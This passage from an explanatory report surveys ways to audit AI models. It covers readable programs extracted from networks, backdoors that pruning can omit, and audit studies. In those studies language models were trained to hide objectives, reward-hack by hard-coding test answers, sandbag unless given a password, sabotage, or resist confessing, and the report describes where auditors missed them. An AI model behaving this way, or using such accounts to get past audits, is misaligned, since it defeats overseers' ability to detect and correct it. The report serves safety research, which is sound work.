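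These programs got more than 99% of the individual symbols right on five of seven small tasks, including reversing and sorting lists of up to eight symbols. Another program was slightly better than an ordinary transformer at picking out names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of about 30 words or fewer. But accuracy fell on longer lists with more kinds of symbol. In the hardest case, the ordinary transformer was more than 50 percentage points ahead.

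The best programs for the seven tasks were between 160 and 892 lines long after automatic pruning. One sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined had about 300 lines and relied partly on rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. A reader could understand each of these rules and still not find a general method for sorting.

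*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) audited programs of this type. One program counted how often each number occurs in a list, and its answers were all correct in its test. But when the list was seven 4s, it output six. The program had counted to seven, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had seven as its answer.

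The researchers then tried all 335,922 possible inputs on another network of the same design, and it got 42 wrong. A test of 2,000 random inputs would have missed all 42 about 78% of the time. Reading the code helped explain the error, and after the researchers added training examples with higher counts, five new networks got every input right.

Researchers have also turned control policies, the rules by which a machine decides what to do next, into readable programs. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama extracted decision trees, or sets of yes-or-no questions, from networks that balanced a pole on a cart or played simple versions of the video game Pong. The trees performed as well as the networks. In the same year Abhinav Verma and colleagues produced short programs that drove a simulated racing car. The programs were slower around the track than a neural network, but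 they drove more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks. These policies all work from a small set of measurements that people had already chosen, such as the position and speed of a ball.

### How far this is from a whole language model

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers they had trained in the ordinary way. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The researchers first translated each network into RASP. This translation preserves the network's behaviour exactly if one component can be simplified without loss. They then removed every part that made little difference to the output.

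The method succeeded on 17 of 28 tasks, all of them simple exercises such as copying a string or checking that brackets match. It worked only on networks that could also handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues suspect that the other networks rely on many special cases, for which no short program exists. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but that it might contain short programs for particular jobs.

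In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy (2026) replaced the process by which networks form certain internal representations with an equation that combines symbols. The networks' behaviour remained largely unchanged, including that of large language models working on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. This suggests that large models have some structure that code could describe, but an equation for one step of a model's work is far from a program for the whole model.

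Kimi K2, a language model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, more than 300 times as many as the largest model in the study of attention heads. Nobody has turned even a small general-purpose language model into readable code from end to end.

### Reading code that nobody wrote

Extracted programs have some advantages for auditors. Yee's reviewers struggled to stay suspicious of a friendly author, which isn't a problem with extracted programs because they have no author. Transformer Programs also reuse a few simple operations, much like the restricted languages Yee recommended, so they are unlikely to contain invisible characters or a name with two meanings. Auditors who doubt that a program came from a particular network can repeat the extraction.

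The main disadvantage of extracted code is that its details are often arbitrary. One MIPS program calculates the running total of a list by starting at 884, subtracting each number in turn and returning 884 minus the result. Starting at zero and adding would give the same answer, and the number 884 has no meaning. Another program checks whether two bits are both 1, which Python can express in a single word. The extracted version uses a six-part formula that includes earlier bits, although these never affect the answer.

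If a person had written either program, an auditor would be right to investigate, because code that remembers earlier inputs for no apparent purpose could be part of a trigger. Such oddities are normal in extracted code, so an auditor who investigates all of them will mostly find nothing, but one who learns to ignore them may miss an oddity that matters.

Names and comments are less helpful than in ordinary code. MIPS calls its variables a, b and c, which is uninformative but not misleading. The programs for attention heads come with descriptions by the language model that wrote them, but these are guesses based on a sample of the head's behaviour. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 and almost all of those in TinyLlama, the best-fitting program was one that the language model had written for a different head. Its description may fit the code, but it was written to explain that other head rather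 than the one the code now replaces.

A fault can also be invisible in the code itself. Lee and colleagues studied a program that had to list the numbers in a sequence from most to least common. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. The program had correctly counted four 4s. Before it used that count, 3 scored 15.9 points for second place and 4 scored 15.8. Using the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 points and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program put 4 in second place as well as first.

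Each line of the program did what it appeared to do. The error came from a separate table of numbers, which holds the weights that turn counts into points. The counting program's missing seven also came from a file of this type. Someone who read only the Python would find neither error.

Lee and colleagues could identify these errors because they knew the right answer to every question. But no rule determines exactly which words a language model should produce when someone asks it, for example, for advice about a business contract. An auditor can therefore follow the whole calculation and still not be able to tell whether the advice is bad on purpose, bad by accident or just unusual.

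### When there is too much code

The program that ranked numbers by frequency had 2,145 lines, not counting the table of weights. At 12 minutes a line, the rate of the Pvote review, one person would need 429 hours to read it, or nearly 11 weeks of full-time work. A Python programmer could do the same task in one line. Before the researchers improved the training, even the best network of this type gave a completely correct answer only 16% of the time. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes in this program and in a later one of 2,022 lines, but did not work out the full method of either.

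Exact translation can produce far more code. Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer network to find the most common letter in a string, and its full translation had 16,201,616 lines. Reading them at the rate of the Pvote review would take 3.2 million hours, or about 1,600 working years. Pruning reduced the program to three lines, which would take 36 minutes to read at the same rate.

A whole language model would probably not shrink this much. If a readable version of a trillion-weight model needed one line for every thousand weights, it would have a billion lines and take 100,000 working years to read. AI reviewers could read it much faster, but they would still need to know what counts as harmful.

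In July 2026, Bau compared the difficulty of understanding AI-written versions of NetHack to that of understanding neural networks: "Every individual line can be read, but the whole program cannot." The original game has 442,901 lines, so even a well-organised copy would be too long for one person to review carefully. Bau proposes that people decide which facts inside the program have to be right and build tools that check those facts while it runs, instead of trying to read everything.

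Bau compares the version described earlier, which deletes a zombie that still has 2 points of health, with another agent's version of the same scene. Both put the same characters on the screen, but the second also reproduces the hidden events of the original game, in which the zombie's health falls to 0 and the pony grows stronger.

Owen Lockwood, who ran the more faithful agent, had altered the original game to record hidden facts after every key press, including each monster's position and health. A tool compared these records with the same facts in the new version and reported the first difference, so the agent had to correct the cause of a mistake instead of just changing what the screen showed. This approach also helped on games that the agents had not seen. In one of them, the other agent's program put a monster three squares from its correct position, but the screen looked right for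 sixty key presses because the monster was in the dark.

### What the readable version leaves out

If the original network stays in use, auditors also need to know how faithful the extracted program is, meaning how closely it matches the network on all the inputs that matter.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same response as the network on at least 90% of test inputs. That threshold is reasonable for learning how a network usually behaves, but much too low for an audit, because a backdoor may affect fewer than one input in a million. Even a program that matched the network on every test input could omit the backdoor.

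Pruning could make such an omission likely. It removes parts of the network that have little effect on a sample of inputs. If some part did nothing until a rare trigger occurred, and the sample didn't include the trigger, that part would seem useless and be removed. The auditors would then receive a short program without the backdoor, which would remain in the original network.

Even without an attacker, simplified versions of a network match it less well on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), simplified copies that seemed faithful on familiar data were less so on other kinds, such as code in a programming language that was not in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that two networks can give the same output by different internal methods. Researchers who find no sign of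 deception in a readable stand-in therefore cannot rule it out in the original network, or even in the stand-in.

The survey recommends testing whether the stand-in's internal steps correspond to the original's, which resembles what Lockwood did with NetHack. This test would be harder with a neural network. NetHack's programmers had already given each monster's health a name and a place in memory, so Lockwood knew what to record. In a network, researchers first have to discover which internal quantities matter and where they are. Lockwood's tool also checked only the facts he had chosen, and a harmful mechanism could involve others.

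Developers could avoid the mismatch by switching off the network and running the extracted program instead. Any backdoor that pruning had removed would then be gone from the running system too. But the program may not work well enough. Lee and colleagues saved a partly trained addition network that got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the program they extracted from it got 14.2%. This is an extreme case, because they extracted the program before training had forced each part to settle on one rule. But after more training, the network's own accuracy had fallen to 56%.

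### Whether training hides things

Nobody is known to have hidden anything in the programs described in this section. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on examples, not to place faults where reviewers tend to miss them. Results from the underhanded code contests or the xz attack may therefore be too pessimistic for auditing honestly trained networks. Experiments with undisguised mistakes are probably a better comparison, but in the online experiment by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers still missed the unfamiliar flaw. Faults in extracted programs are likely to be unfamiliar too.

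This reassurance has limits. Someone who tampers with the training data can deliberately put a backdoor into a network. A very capable model might also learn to hide its aims, and its behaviour during an audit would then be a poor guide to what it does later. And when a language model writes the readable programs, as it did for the attention heads, the code again has an author that the auditors may have no reason to trust.

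Auditing could also create a similar problem without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train a network, extract a program from it and show the program to auditors. If the auditors object, the developers train another network and try again. After enough attempts, the auditors will accept a program, either because it is harmless or because they can't see its faults. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence that the program is harmless when it comes after more attempts.

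An extracted program, like code that people write, may not show whether a fault was deliberate. The counting program would look the same if someone had deliberately omitted the examples that needed a seven from its training data.

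## Audits of AI models with a known flaw

In the most direct test of readable AI, experimenters would turn networks whose flaws they know into code and mix in some harmless programs. They would then count how many flawed programs auditors catch and how many harmless ones they wrongly flag. Perhaps nobody has run this full test yet, but researchers have tested parts of it, including whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works.

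### Seeing the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a simple sum, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these numbers, and others saw only the model's answer. The model used two features of the apartment for some participants and eight for others. Participants who could see inside a model got the same apartments and predictions as those who couldn't, so any difference between them came from how the researchers presented the model.

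In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for a one-bedroom home. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's answers, so a failure to understand the model doesn't explain the result. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. The published test statistics imply a modest effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second.

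Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, it returned, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms.

The participants were members of the public pricing one apartment at a time, whereas an auditor can read the formula first and then look for an apartment it would misprice. The researchers chose the apartment with three bathrooms this way, because they could see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a model they couldn't see into. The results are therefore compatible with readable code being useful in an audit. They give more reason to doubt that users will catch a readable system's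 mistakes while relying on it for something else.

### Scoring how readable a program is

Researchers who write control policies as programs tend to show one or two examples and say that people can understand such programs. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, object that nobody had checked this systematically. They add that a neural network is also a program, written in a language for adding layers and nodes, so writing a policy as a program does not guarantee that people can read it.

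Testing programs on human programmers is slow and expensive, so they built a score called LINT that uses language models instead:

1. A language model reads the program and explains it in ordinary language, without going line by line.
2. Another copy of the model checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy has to write a new explanation.
3. A further copy, which sees the explanation but not the program, tries five times to write a program that fits it.
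4. The researchers compare the behaviour of the original with that of the best attempt.

If πᵢ is one of n programs, πᵢ′ is its reconstruction and B measures how similarly the two behave, from 0 to 1, then

LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(πᵢ, πᵢ′).

With GPT-4 in all the roles, ten ordinary C programs scored 1, while ten programs for the same tasks that had won prizes in the obfuscated code contest scored 0. These are extreme cases, and a model that recognises that a program calculates square roots can write another one with almost no help from the rest of the explanation.

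The more useful test involved 20 programs that a computer had written to play a simple strategy game. The reconstructions chose the same action as the originals 94% of the time. Adding ten useless lines to each program lowered this to 87%, and adding 23 lowered it to 73%, the same as for a different program picked at random from the set. The example that Bashir and colleagues present as typical has only ten lines, so the useless lines may have outnumbered the rest. Adding 71 useless lines to Java programs written by people lowered agreement less, from 98% to 85%.

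Code extracted from networks is often full of arbitrary details. One program, for example, starts counting at 884. If such details confuse readers as much as the useless lines confused GPT-4, an extracted program could be short and still hard to explain.

A high score would not show that a program is free of harmful behaviour, because a reconstruction without the original's backdoor would still get full marks if the test games never triggered the backdoor. The score also depends on the assumption that people can understand any program that a language model can rebuild from a description. Bashir (2024) states this assumption openly in *LINT*, a thesis on the same work, and still regards studies with human users as the gold standard.

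### Recovering the rule behind a network

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small trained networks and challenged people to work out the rule behind the labels in each network's training data and explain how the network worked. Casper thought researchers who study the insides of networks too often choose examples that suit their methods, so he set them problems they had not picked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, spending about 24 working hours on each before they tested and wrote up their answers.

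One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two groups. Casper had put pictures that were very similar to or very different from a particular picture of a 1 in one group, and the rest in the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, found one set of neurons that responded to the 1 and another that responded to its negative. Their rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures, and Casper confirmed that it was correct. But Casper had published the picture of the 1 as a hint. According to Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, this allowed someone else to find the rule by playing with the model, without examining its insides.

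The other network received two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule for the correct answers was a short program involving powers, square roots and a remainder. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find this rule, but they found that the network had largely memorised the pattern of correct answers. It used two filters and answered 1 when a pair of numbers passed both. They argued that nobody could read Casper's rule off the network because the network had never learned it. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", although it had asked for the rule.

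Casper's decision seems right for an auditor, because a network's behaviour depends on the mechanism it learned rather than the rule its trainer had in mind. But the result is discouraging for turning networks into short programs, because training produced a network that did not contain the few lines of code that generated its labels.

The explanation was also incomplete. In its simplest form, the two filters gave the same answer as the full network for 91.5% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs and a different answer for about 1,100. If a backdoor responded to one particular pair, that pair could easily be among the 1,100. The solvers were not looking for anything so rare, since Casper's rule determined every label and any input could give them evidence about it.

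A small network can still be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the AI safety research organisation ARC, presents a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights that nobody had yet interpreted. ARC also has a different standard for a solution. An explanation must yield an estimate of how large the network's errors are, derived from how the network works. ARC compares this estimate with what it could learn by running the network on samples.

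### Finding planted triggers in an image model

Casper later helped organise a competition that was closer to an audit. The organisers planted 16 backdoors, which they called trojans, in a network that recognises objects in photographs. Pasting a small picture into the photograph triggered some of them. A smiley face, for example, usually made the network label the photograph "bullfrog". Everyday objects such as forks triggered others, as did visual styles such as the texture of jellybeans.

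The organisers revealed the triggers for 12 of the backdoors, and entrants had to produce pictures or captions that would help other people recognise them. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had reached 49%. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry set a new record. Several methods have now helped people identify the pasted pictures and the everyday objects, but people still have trouble identifying the styles.

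The other four triggers were secret, and a correct guess counted as a solution however it was reached. Entrants knew what answer each backdoor caused, but not what triggered it. For example, they knew that some object made the network label an image a drum, and had to discover that the object was a carrot. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers, and the five together identified 15 of a possible 20.

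This result is encouraging, but an auditor would rarely know which wrong answer to investigate. Both entries that found every trigger also compared the network with one that had no backdoors, which a real auditor may not have. The organisers chose triggers that people can recognise and name, unlike the mathematically undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved possible.

### Hidden objectives in language models

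In 2025 Anthropic ran an audit of a language model that its researchers had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the developers did not intend. Four human teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Two of the methods from that study take the model out of its usual role of writing the assistant's side of a conversation. An auditor can have it write the user's next message, or remove the chat format and have it continue a piece of text. Its output may then include information that it learned to withhold only when answering as the assistant.

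Three of the four teams found the model's objective, which is a good result, but they all examined the same model, so this is weak evidence of how often people would find other objectives. The exercise also included no harmless models designed to look suspicious, and human auditors can't repeat it once they know the answer.

Researchers have since used AI auditors, which can start each audit afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an auditor that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

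In AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

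The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. These figures are generous because the auditor was allowed ten guesses, and an auditor in a real case would have to follow up all ten.

The averages conceal large differences between behaviours and between the ways researchers planted them. Using conversation alone, the auditor identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest models and 22% with the hardest. The easiest had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and had received stronger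 training against confessing.

### Evidence that auditors fail to use

Some of the AuditBench tools read or alter the calculations inside a model. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. Tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs did better overall.

One reason is that the auditor often had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model had a planted tendency to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool for reading the model's internal activity correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the model an impossible programming problem. The Hack-a-Vote students had similar trouble with the faulty comparison of candidates.

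The result may not apply directly to readable code, because an auditor could see in the code exactly what the computer will do next, whereas these tools may produce a list of loosely related topics. But the auditor would still have to work out from that what harm the code could cause, and Sheshadri and colleagues found this step harder than producing the evidence.

Examining models' internal activity was more useful in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. It tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Tools that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity worked much better than reading transcripts of their answers, but they also raised false alarms that the auditors had difficulty telling from real ones.

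### When some of the models are harmless

The sandbagging audit is especially informative because it included harmless models. One team prepared five models, of which two hid their abilities unless the question contained a password and three performed normally. The team could also give any of the models strange habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

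Three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models, or 32 per model. They caught one of the two that were hiding their abilities, but missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. They classified one model correctly, whereas accusing every model without examining any would have got two right.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. They caught the one they had missed earlier, but still classified only two of five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of both dishonest models. It sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training anyway, because it stops models from holding back even if developers can't tell which ones are doing so.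 Defences that disable a backdoor without finding it work on the same principle.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more successful test at Anthropic, in which a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. But nobody had trained those three models to conceal the sabotage, whereas the auditors in the sandbagging study faced opponents who had designed both the sandbagging and the harmless models to fool them. Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate in either study, but the difference fits the evidence from ordinary code, where auditors did well at finding careless flaws and badly when someone was trying to fool them.

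### Auditors who expect to find something

In all of these audits, the auditors knew or suspected that the model had a flaw. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false alarm rate for clean models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor is told that a model may have exactly one hidden behaviour. It can answer that there is none, but it is also told to commit to the most likely behaviour "even if the evidence is weak". This is a sensible way to test whether a method can detect anything, but it would produce many false alarms on ordinary models.

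The answer key can also be wrong, as it was for some of the vote-counting programs, and an auditor can't fairly be blamed for missing a behaviour that hardly ever occurs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models before an experiment. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The paper's method for exposing hidden behaviour then worked on all seven, but in those models the behaviour was already easy to see. The main AuditBench results come from a larger model, so their answer key may be more accurate.

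Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that models pick up by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier to find, because brief training on one narrow behaviour changes only a small part of the model. Taylor and colleagues point out that a flaw someone has deliberately trained a model to hide could be harder to find than an accidental one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) leaves open whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours will help them find accidental ones.

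## Machine-checked proof in place of reading

In most of the cases so far, an auditor had to notice that something was wrong. With a machine-checked proof, the author must instead prove that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. A small trusted checker checks the proof, so nobody has to read the code. Skill at hiding things no longer helps the author, because a program that breaks its specification has no valid proof, however innocent it looks.

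Tegmark and Omohundro base their plan for controlling powerful AI on machine-checked proof. An AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker, and people control the specification. They also want hardware that runs only programs that have a valid proof. They think the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" to verify easily, so developers would first turn what a network has learned into code. The network could write the code itself, or a second AI could extract it from the network's weights, as MIPS does with very small networks. They admit that having the network write the code may require an AI as capable as those the plan is meant to control.

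The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a 300-line checker. One person could read it in 60 hours at the Pvote review's rate of 12 minutes a line, and the same checker could then be used for every program.

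*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro also helped write, adds a "world model" to the specification and the checker. This is a mathematical description of the effects of an AI's actions. A proof that those actions won't injure anyone needs one because most harm happens outside the computer. The guarantee can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

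### A proof about a vote counter

The task in Horn's vote-counting contest is small enough to show how this works. An honest program could look like this in Python, where "+= 1" adds one to a total:

```
kerry = bush = nader = other = 0
for vote in ballots:
    if vote == "K":
        kerry += 1
    elif vote == "B":
        bush += 1
    elif vote == "N":
        nader += 1
    else:
        other += 1
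```

Suppose the specification is that the four totals add up to the number of votes. A test can confirm this only for the lists of votes that somebody tries, while a proof covers every possible list:

1. Before the first vote, the program has read no votes and the totals add up to 0.
2. Each vote adds 1 to exactly one total. If the totals matched the number of votes read before this vote, they still match after it.
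3. The totals therefore add up to the number of votes at the end, however long the list is.

The checker compares each step of the proof with the rules for what Python instructions do. If the program secretly dropped a vote for Kerry on election day, step 2 would be false and the proof would fail, even if nobody had guessed the trigger.

But the same specification would accept a program that counts every K as a vote for Bush, because the totals would still add up. A better specification requires Kerry's total to equal the number of Ks, and likewise for the other candidates. This rules out the cheating, but the specification is then almost as long as the program, so the auditor saves little reading.

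Proof saves more work when a task is easier to state than to do. A sorting program has to return the same items in order, and that is the whole specification for both a five-line program and the roughly 300-line one that Friedman and colleagues extracted from a network. A proof also lets an auditor ignore arbitrary details. An auditor who has a proof that the MIPS program starting at 884 always returns the right total doesn't need to know why it starts there.

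### How verified software has held up

Programmers call software verified if it comes with such a proof. Verified software has a good record, and its faults have mostly been in places the proofs did not cover.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

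One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. The researchers found six mistranslations caused by the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation steps, compared with 124 in the optimisation steps of two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the code. The researchers tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations.

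Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three formally verified research systems that keep matching copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer, two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. In more than eight months of looking, they found no bugs in the proved protocols, although mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

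A more recent test involved lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked lean-zip in April 2026, after the researcher removed the proofs so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs, and a way to crash lean-zip through the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified.

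| | Proved code | Specification or processor model | Unproved code | Tools and supporting software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (mistranslations) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These tests were designed to find accidental bugs. Random inputs would hardly ever set off a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the clean results are weak evidence against one. The proofs are better evidence because they cover every input. But the table also suggests that a malicious author would target the code just outside the proof. A proof covering only the login program OpenSSH would not have stopped the xz attack, which came in through a library loaded alongside it.

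### What AI has changed

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The engineers behind seL4, a verified operating system core, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) found considerable disagreement about whether proving software correct was practical beyond a few costly, life-critical projects.

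The ImperialViolet blogger wrote a simple decompression program in Lean and asked language models to prove four properties of its decoding table. Several models could do this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change the code to make the proofs easier, and the program ran ten times slower than the standard one.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the largest example, a Lean proof of the theorem that a team of AI agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines and proves about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at the rate of the Pvote review would take 1,300 working years, but nobody has to read it because Lean checked every step. By September, AI-written Lean had become so ordinary that the achievement "hardly caused a stir", in the words of the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

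In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and asked language models to write code that met them and prove that it did. On most tasks the models had five attempts, and they saw the checker's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus do much of the proving automatically, which may explain part of the gap, though the three sets of tasks also differ. On the easier job of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

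Those figures are more than a year old, and today's models would probably do better. Most of the tasks also involved a single function, so they are a poor guide to programs as large as an extracted language model.

Most such benchmarks don't require the model to write the specification, which is the work that Tegmark and Omohundro reserve for people. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified code, and only two of them do. High scores on the other six show that AI can prove what it is told to prove, but somebody still has to decide what that should be. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, thinks this decision is the part that people may be unable to hand over.

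### Auditing the specification

A specification is shorter than the program, but somebody still has to read it, and a malicious author can write it to permit harmful behaviour. For example, a specification for vote-counting software might require the candidates' totals to add up to the number of ballots cast. That rule sounds responsible, but a program can satisfy it while giving every vote to the wrong candidate.

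The main theorem about lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy this. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, so it doesn't rule out the program returning altered data when it opens a file crafted by an attacker.

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar gap in IronFleet, one of the three systems they studied. A network sometimes delivers the same request twice, and IronFleet had code to ignore the second copy. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not cover duplicates. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug. An attacker who knew about it could have removed the protection without invalidating the proof.

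The researchers tried two ways of finding such gaps:

- They built a tool that disables small parts of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the tool removed. In three IronFleet functions the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against duplicates without failing verification.
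- They proved consequences of the specification itself. IronFleet came with a simple counter, and they proved that one request to add to it could leave it at any value. That would alert a reader who had found nothing wrong with the specification.

The first method can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both the program and the specification. For example, a voting program that never shuffled its votes would pass if its specification didn't mention shuffling.

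It also helps if somebody else has already written the specification. Anthropic used a tool to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Lean's main library of mathematics, so readers didn't have to trust Anthropic's wording. Few programs have an independent specification like that. Even Bursuc and colleagues, who were trying to write good specifications, found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

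Specifications also change more often than theorems. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a mathematician repairs a broken proof without altering the theorem, whereas many changes to software alter what it is supposed to do. Each change to the specification gives a malicious author another chance to hide something harmful in it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Pvote experiment with flaws planted in a specification. A 100-line specification would be as long as the section of code in which Yee's reviewers missed a bug, and most people find formal notation harder to read than Python. The case for proof therefore depends on keeping specifications much shorter than 100 lines.

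### Harms without a definition

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". Deception is also hard to specify, because whether a sentence deceives depends on what the speaker knows and what the listener will conclude from it. Manipulation is harder still, because people disagree about when ordinary persuasion becomes manipulation.

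Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or having a system learn a range of them. The second suggestion partly defeats the purpose, because a learned specification may be another neural network that somebody has to audit.

A vague harm such as loss of privacy can sometimes be defined precisely enough for proof. Under differential privacy, a published statistic must be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. Amazon adds the random noise this requires using a program with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, according to Lean (2026). Differential privacy covers only part of what people mean by privacy.

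Even a good definition has to match reality. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. For example, a researcher broke some versions of differential privacy by exploiting the way computers round numbers, which is a gap between the program and reality. The winning contract in the 2022 Solidity contest similarly relied on two functions running in an unexpected order. A checker with the correct rule for that order would have rejected a proof that the notice period protected users, but one whose designers had made the same assumption as the judges would have accepted it.

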